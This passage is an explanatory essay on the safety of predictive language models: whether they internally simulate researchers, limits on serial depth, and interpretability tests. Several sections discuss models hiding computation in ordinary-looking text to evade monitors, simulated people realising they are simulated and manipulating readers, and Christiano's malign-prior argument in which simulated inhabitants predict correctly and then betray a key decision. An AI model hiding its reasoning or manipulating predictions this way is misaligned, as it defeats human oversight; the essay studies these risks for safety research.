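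Rubi Hudson, another coauthor, has since worked on asking models for a separate prediction for each possible response. The model in the example would report both the 90% and the 30%, and the funder could choose without making either prediction false. Hudson acknowledges that this approach brings new problems.

### Why interest faded

About a year after the paper appeared, Hudson wrote that it had received mostly positive reactions but little discussion, and that even its authors had mostly turned to other work. Hudson blamed the paper's size, since it tried both to introduce predictive models as a research area and to propose a particular way of using them.

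A critic who replied to Hudson gave a more fundamental reason. Ordinary training might enable one generation of models to greatly speed up safety research, while careful conditioning might get the same help only from models two generations later. Developers who relied on conditioning would then have to wait for those later models, which would be more capable and therefore more dangerous. Hudson largely agreed about the models of the time, but expected developers to build the more powerful ones anyway. Someone would then have to deal with hostile authors and self-fulfilling predictions, whatever the models were used for.

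## Simulated researchers inside a predictive model

When a user asks a model what a researcher will report a year from now, the model can skip most of her reasoning if the question has a shortcut. If a kind of question has no shortcut and the model still consistently answers it correctly, its answers must have taken about as many steps as the research, either when the user asked or earlier, during training. But a computation that long doesn't have to reproduce her reasoning.

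### The cook and the safe

The physicists Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, studied this problem because it bears on free will. Their example is a cook, John Smith, who can make thousands of breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One evening, scientists scan John and his apartment in perfect detail and lock the data in a safe with a powerful computer, which works out what he will cook.

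Krumm and Müller argue that whether John chose freely depends on whether the computer had to represent his memory of his wife to predict his decision correctly. If every successful prediction has to include something that plays the role of that memory, John can reasonably call his thoughts the source of his decision. This holds whether the computer finishes before breakfast or long after it.

They call this property computational sourcehood. A process has it if attempts to reproduce its outputs typically succeed only by simulating everything functionally relevant in it, step by step and almost exactly. Irreducibility rules out fast predictors, whereas sourcehood would mean that even slow ones contain a copy of the process. If a researcher's work has this property, a model that predicts her exactly must contain a functional copy of her.

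Krumm and Müller conjecture that sourcehood is common. Their formal version concerns a universal machine U, which receives a description p of any machine T and an input x, and must produce the same output as T. A configuration, written C, is a full record of a machine at one moment, including the contents of its tapes. U simulates T if a fixed decoding rule φ can recover every configuration of T, in order, from the configurations of U:

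C_T(x, t) = φ(C_U(px, τ(t))),

where τ(t) is the moment when U has finished simulating step t. The universal machines in textbooks satisfy this condition. They keep a list of T's rules and a copy of its tape, and they update the copy one step at a time.

### Four attempts at a conjecture

The conjecture can't hold for every T. Krumm and Müller give the counterexample of a machine that calculates an enormous prime number and then outputs nothing. A universal machine could recognise this program and output nothing without calculating the prime. Their second version required U to simulate infinitely many machines, but these might be trivial variants of one another, so the third required the set of simulated machines to be "sufficiently diverse".

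The difficulty is then deciding which decoding rules to allow. If any computable rule is allowed, a machine that only counts upwards "simulates" everything, because the rule can read the input and the count t, run T for t steps itself, and report the result. Requiring the rule to be fast doesn't help, because the counter makes one mark per step, and a rule that takes time proportional to the number of marks still has time to run T.

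Requiring a simple rule creates the opposite problem, because it can exclude real simulations. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that encrypts its copy of T's tape and decrypts only the cells it is working on. The machine simulates each step, but no simple rule can decode the simulation. Their argument for this is informal and depends on three stated assumptions.

Their final version requires a rule that preserves structure, so that if two configurations of T are nearly the same, the matching configurations of U are too. This excludes the counter, because changing a single bit on T's tape might correspond to a completely different count. But they couldn't define "nearly the same" satisfactorily and left the conjecture unproved.

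Even a proof of the conjecture would not settle the question for language models. The conjecture is about machines that reproduce the output of every program exactly, whereas a predictive model gives probabilities for a limited range of questions. The conjecture also allows exceptions, and a particular researcher could be one.

### A table with every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whatever a person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and gives the next line. It could pass for human in a test of that length without doing any reasoning. Block concluded that intelligence depends on both a machine's answers and how it produces them.

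A table listing a verdict for every research question could likewise be correct with no researcher inside, so accurate prediction doesn't logically require a simulation at the moment of answering. But the table would be too large to build. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁵⁴² possible questions of 100 tokens, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. And if there is no shortcut to the answers, whoever filled in the table would have had to do the research for each entry beforehand, perhaps by running simulated researchers.

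Brown-Cohen and colleagues excluded lookup tables from their definition of depth. They considered it unreasonable to conclude that a network isn't doing sophisticated serial reasoning just because a table could store all its answers. Real networks are also far too small to be such tables. The 27 billion parameters of the largest Gemma 3 take up about 54 gigabytes, which is enough space for many published results but not for the answers to all the questions nobody has asked yet.

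### Predicting the conclusion but not the thoughts

John's neighbour may have noticed that John makes the Canadian omelette on the same date every year. The neighbour can then predict that breakfast from a calendar, which contains nothing that corresponds to John's grief. Similarly, a model might have learned that a certain battery researcher trusts accelerated ageing tests and recommends whichever electrolyte does best in them. It can then predict her recommendation by comparing three test results. This is a coarse-graining of the researcher, because it leaves out the thoughts that lead to her conclusion.

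The coarse model fails when an unusual detail matters. If a note in the data mentions that the oven's thermostat was broken, the researcher will reject the tests, but the model will still predict that she will pick the winner. Developers could add a rule about thermostats, then one about contaminated samples, and so on. A model that predicted her correctly in all such cases would need a part that responds to evidence much as she does. That part would be a functional copy of her professional judgement, though it might leave out her childhood, her moods and her inner speech.

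A model that predicts the researcher's report may also have to represent the people around her, such as a colleague who talks her out of a bad idea. Hubinger and colleagues consider it implausible that a capable language model simulates only the author of a text, because what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings.

### How a year of thought compares with a forward pass

A neuron takes roughly ten milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so a brain can do about 100 serial steps per second. A working year of 250 eight-hour days contains 7.2 million seconds, or about 7 × 10⁸ serial steps. This is about 60,000 times the upper bound of 11,662 on the depth of the largest Gemma 3 model.

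*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives bounds for newer models. DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model, which produces many tokens in parallel and revises them over several rounds, so its depth depends on whether people can read the states it passes between rounds.

| Model | Upper bound on depth | Time for as many neural steps | Bounds needed to equal a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 2 minutes | 62,000 |
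| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 3.5 minutes | 34,000 |
| DiffusionGemma, states readable | 23,571 | 4 minutes | 31,000 |
| DiffusionGemma, states unreadable | 608,016 | 1.7 hours | 1,200 |

A neuron combines thousands of inputs in one step. A circuit needs about a dozen units of depth to do the same, so the year might correspond to about 10¹⁰ units of circuit depth. But the researcher spends many of her neural steps walking to the laboratory or reading email, and a simulation of her work could leave those out.

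The total amount of computation gives another rough limit. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match what a human brain can do. At that rate, a working year takes about 7 × 10²¹ operations. Gemma 3 27B does around 5 × 10¹⁰ operations for each token. Even with a prompt of 128,000 tokens, it does only about 7 × 10¹⁵ operations before it starts to answer, which is equivalent to about seven seconds of brain activity at Carlsmith's rate.

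These figures make a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a year's research in one forward pass very implausible, but they don't rule out a coarser one. Someone who dictated their thoughts at 150 words a minute throughout a 2,000-hour working year would produce 18 million words, or about 24 million tokens. If those words were enough to reach the conclusion, a model could simulate the year in far fewer steps than the brain used. The bound limits only the length of a hidden simulation, so it wouldn't apply to a model that found a shortcut to the answer, however hard the question.

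### Where a longer simulation could take place

Gemma 3 27B could reach 7 × 10⁸ serial steps by writing about 62,000 tokens of reasoning. But each token carries at most 18 bits from the last layer back to the first. Later passes can also read what earlier passes stored, but only at layers above the one that produced it. The model therefore has to keep writing out the intermediate conclusions of a long simulation in words, where people can read them.

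People can follow such a simulation only if its words mean what they appear to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer could in theory hide a computation inside ordinary-looking text, and they expect developers could train a model to do so. But in the tests they cite, models that needed written reasoning to solve a task struggled to hide that reasoning from a monitor.

A recurrent design would let a model simulate researchers less visibly. Redwood Research points to "full-bandwidth transformers", which can pass an unreadable internal state from token to token through an entire text. Memory that persists between conversations could extend this chain of hidden steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that if a model can store its internal state, read it back later and continue, neither the number of layers nor the length of the text limits the chain's depth. The depth of open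 models has grown only slowly in recent years, by Redwood Research's measure.

The simulation could also have happened in another model. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. Redwood Research warns that distillation might give a model with little hidden depth abilities it could not have learned alone, and asks companies to disclose when they train on the outputs of models with much greater depth.

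### Simulated reasoners with aims of their own

A simulated researcher might want something other than an accurate prediction. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a related problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), in which the aims belong to the model itself. They called a trained model a mesa-optimiser if it searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own, which may differ from the one it was trained on. A pure predictor might have no such aims and still represent a person who has them.

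The simulated researcher can affect the outside world only through the text the model outputs. As long as the simulation is accurate, this text is what the real researcher would have written, so she is no more dangerous than the real one. She poses a separate danger only if she acts differently because she is in a simulation.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a simulated person might realize they are in a simulation. Every simulation contains some errors, which the person might notice, or they could infer it from their situation. For example, if a company made its decisions by asking a model to continue an interview with Bill Gates, the simulated Gates might work out from the questions that someone was using his answers to run a company. He might then try to influence whoever was reading them.

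Simulated people who merely believe they live in a simulation would do no harm, since some real people believe the same. The problem arises if simulated people get evidence that real people don't have. The model might prevent this by making them overlook inconsistencies, but they would then be less observant than real people, which could make its predictions worse. Hubinger and colleagues, who class the problem as a minor challenge, suggest describing situations that could plausibly occur, so that nobody in them has reason to be suspicious. The problem also requires a simulation detailed enough to contain someone who can notice inconsistencies, and a model that only compares three test results doesn't contain anyone.

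### Christiano's argument about the Solomonoff prior

Paul Christiano has described a stranger way for simulated reasoners to influence a prediction. His argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, an idealised predictor that assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the observations so far. A program n bits long gets weight 2⁻ⁿ, regardless of how long it takes to run.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) illustrates the argument with the task of predicting what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from the beginning and picks out the typing. The second program takes vastly longer to run but may be shorter, because the starting conditions of a universe can be simpler than those of a room. A third program might simulate a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

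Those inhabitants could work out that predictors elsewhere give weight to programs like the one they live in. They might predict correctly for a long time, then output whatever served their own aims when an important decision depended on the next prediction. The program needs no extra code for this betrayal because the inhabitants decide on it themselves.

Xu estimates that a program for a universe with purposeful inhabitants might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes. The observations that identify a particular important decision would take at least a million bytes, so including such a universe would add comparatively little length. The inhabitants also gain by ignoring cases they don't care about. If only one universe in a million to a billion and one decision in a thousand matter to them, they can favour those cases by a factor equivalent to 30 to 40 bits of program length.

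Several steps in this argument are open to doubt. The inhabitants can't see which part of their universe the program outputs, so they may not know how to control it. Simulating other universes would also use resources they could put to other purposes, and the efforts of civilisations with opposite aims might cancel out. Xu replies that they could target the simplest output channels, and that a few simple universes might dominate any given decision. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth gives the argument some credence because the Solomonoff prior doesn't allow for the predictor being part of the universe, but he still has many reservations. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that the reasoning doesn't depend on the Solomonoff prior.

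*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* applies the argument to a case close to a year of research, in which a person thinks for a year in a sealed room and a predictor has to predict what they will write. Penalising slow programs would probably not solve the problem, according to the essay. Simulating a whole universe takes far longer than simulating one room, but a program could reason abstractly about what the aliens would do without simulating them. A commenter objected that the program would still have to simulate the aliens to predict which message they would send. The danger from a fast predictor therefore depends on whether a program can work out the aliens' decisions without simulating them.

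For current language models the danger seems remote. Training adjusts one network instead of weighing up every possible program, and a forward pass is too small to simulate a year of one person's neural activity, let alone a civilisation. A hostile AI that is described in the training data, or is plausible given that data, could still influence the model's predictions without the model doing either of these things.

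### When a model of a person might be a person

The other worry, which Yudkowsky raised in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), is that an AI trying to predict people as accurately as possible might build models detailed enough to be people. A good enough model of Yudkowsky, asked whether it was conscious, would say yes for much the same reasons he would. The AI might also try millions of such models and delete each one that made a wrong prediction.

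Yudkowsky proposed a test called a nonperson predicate. It must return 1 for anything that is a person, and may return 0 or 1 for anything that isn't. A result of 0 therefore guarantees that a program isn't a person and is safe to run, but a result of 1 doesn't show whether it is a person. The test doesn't require a full theory of consciousness, because it can give any number of false positives. A test that returned 0 only for a pocket calculator's program would be valid but almost useless, and Yudkowsky didn't have a useful one.

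Nobody knows how low a limit on serial depth would have to be to ensure that a predictive model's computation doesn't constitute a person. A computation of ten steps is presumably too short, but a forward pass with as many serial steps as two minutes of neural activity isn't obviously too short.

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that such a model couldn't be conscious because it would contain abstractions in place of real detail. He answered that an element labelled "abstract" is still part of a working computation, and asked how anyone could know that the whole wasn't sentient. This is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't show that coarse models are conscious. The calendar that predicts John's omelette plainly isn't John. Nobody knows where a person would begin between that calendar and a complete simulation of his brain, and one commenter doubted that there is a sharp boundary.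 Another pointed out that novelists also simulate people and often make them suffer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of harm "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to study human psychology and destroys them once it has learned enough. Arbital's *Mindcrime* distinguishes between models of individual humans, models of whole civilisations, and parts of the AI's own machinery that happen to be sapient. The Solomonoff argument could lead to mind crime against whole civilisations if an AI tried to work out in detail what the aliens who might be simulating it want.

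Some philosophers and neuroscientists deny that any such computation could be conscious. John Searle argued in 1980 that a simulated mind has no real understanding, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Critics usually reply that a simulated calculation still gives a real result, so whether Searle is right depends on whether consciousness is more like rain or arithmetic. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch (2015) rely on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical causes and effects within a system. The theory implies that an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect simulation of a brain.

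If they are right, a predictor can simulate researchers in any detail without wronging them. This wouldn't make its output any safer to read, because an unconscious simulation of a manipulative person would produce the same text as a conscious one.

### What would reveal an internal simulation

A model can predict accurately by using a shortcut, so showing that it simulates the research would require finding internal states that correspond to successive stages of the work and showing that the answer depends on them. Suppose a test in spring leads the battery researcher to change the coating in summer, which affects a second test in autumn. If a model simulates her, altering its representation of the spring result should change its representations of the coating and the autumn test, and then its prediction. Experiments on chess networks have found something similar for a few future moves.

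Krumm and Müller's counterexamples show two ways to misread such an experiment. If the probe is too powerful, it may compute the researcher's next step itself instead of reading it from the network's internal numbers, just as the decoding rule for the counter runs the machine that the counter supposedly simulates. Simple probes and comparisons with untrained networks reduce this risk. The encrypted machine shows the opposite mistake, because a simulation could be running even though no simple probe can find it.

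Written reasoning allows more direct tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe evaluations in which experimenters secretly change a prompt, then check whether someone who sees only the model's reasoning can tell. In other evaluations, the reader has to identify which steps the model used to reach a correct answer. For internal states, researchers have developed natural language autoencoders, which turn a network's internal numbers into text and then reconstruct the numbers from that text. Redwood Research doesn't count the text as readable if developers have strongly optimised it for reconstructing the numbers, because its words may have become a code for them.

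The most detailed findings on how language models represent other minds concern beliefs. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B short stories about two characters. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes is in the bottle. The model attached markers to each character, container and drink according to the order in which they appeared, and later used the markers to look up the answer. When the story mentioned that Carla could see Bob, the model created another marker that linked the two and used it to update Carla's beliefs. When the researchers swapped the markers, the answers changed as expected.

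The model therefore kept track of who knew what by bookkeeping, with no step that corresponds to Carla watching Bob and drawing a conclusion. But these stories need very little reasoning, so a model might do something more elaborate when a harder question requires it.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues studied how models represent whole characters by recording the internal states of three open models as they played hundreds of roles. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the models' usual helpful assistant. This helps identify what kind of character is speaking, but not what the character is thinking. To find a simulated researcher, someone would have to combine the two approaches. They would give the model a story in which the researcher's conclusion depends on several results in sequence, then alter each result inside the network to see which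 later ones change.
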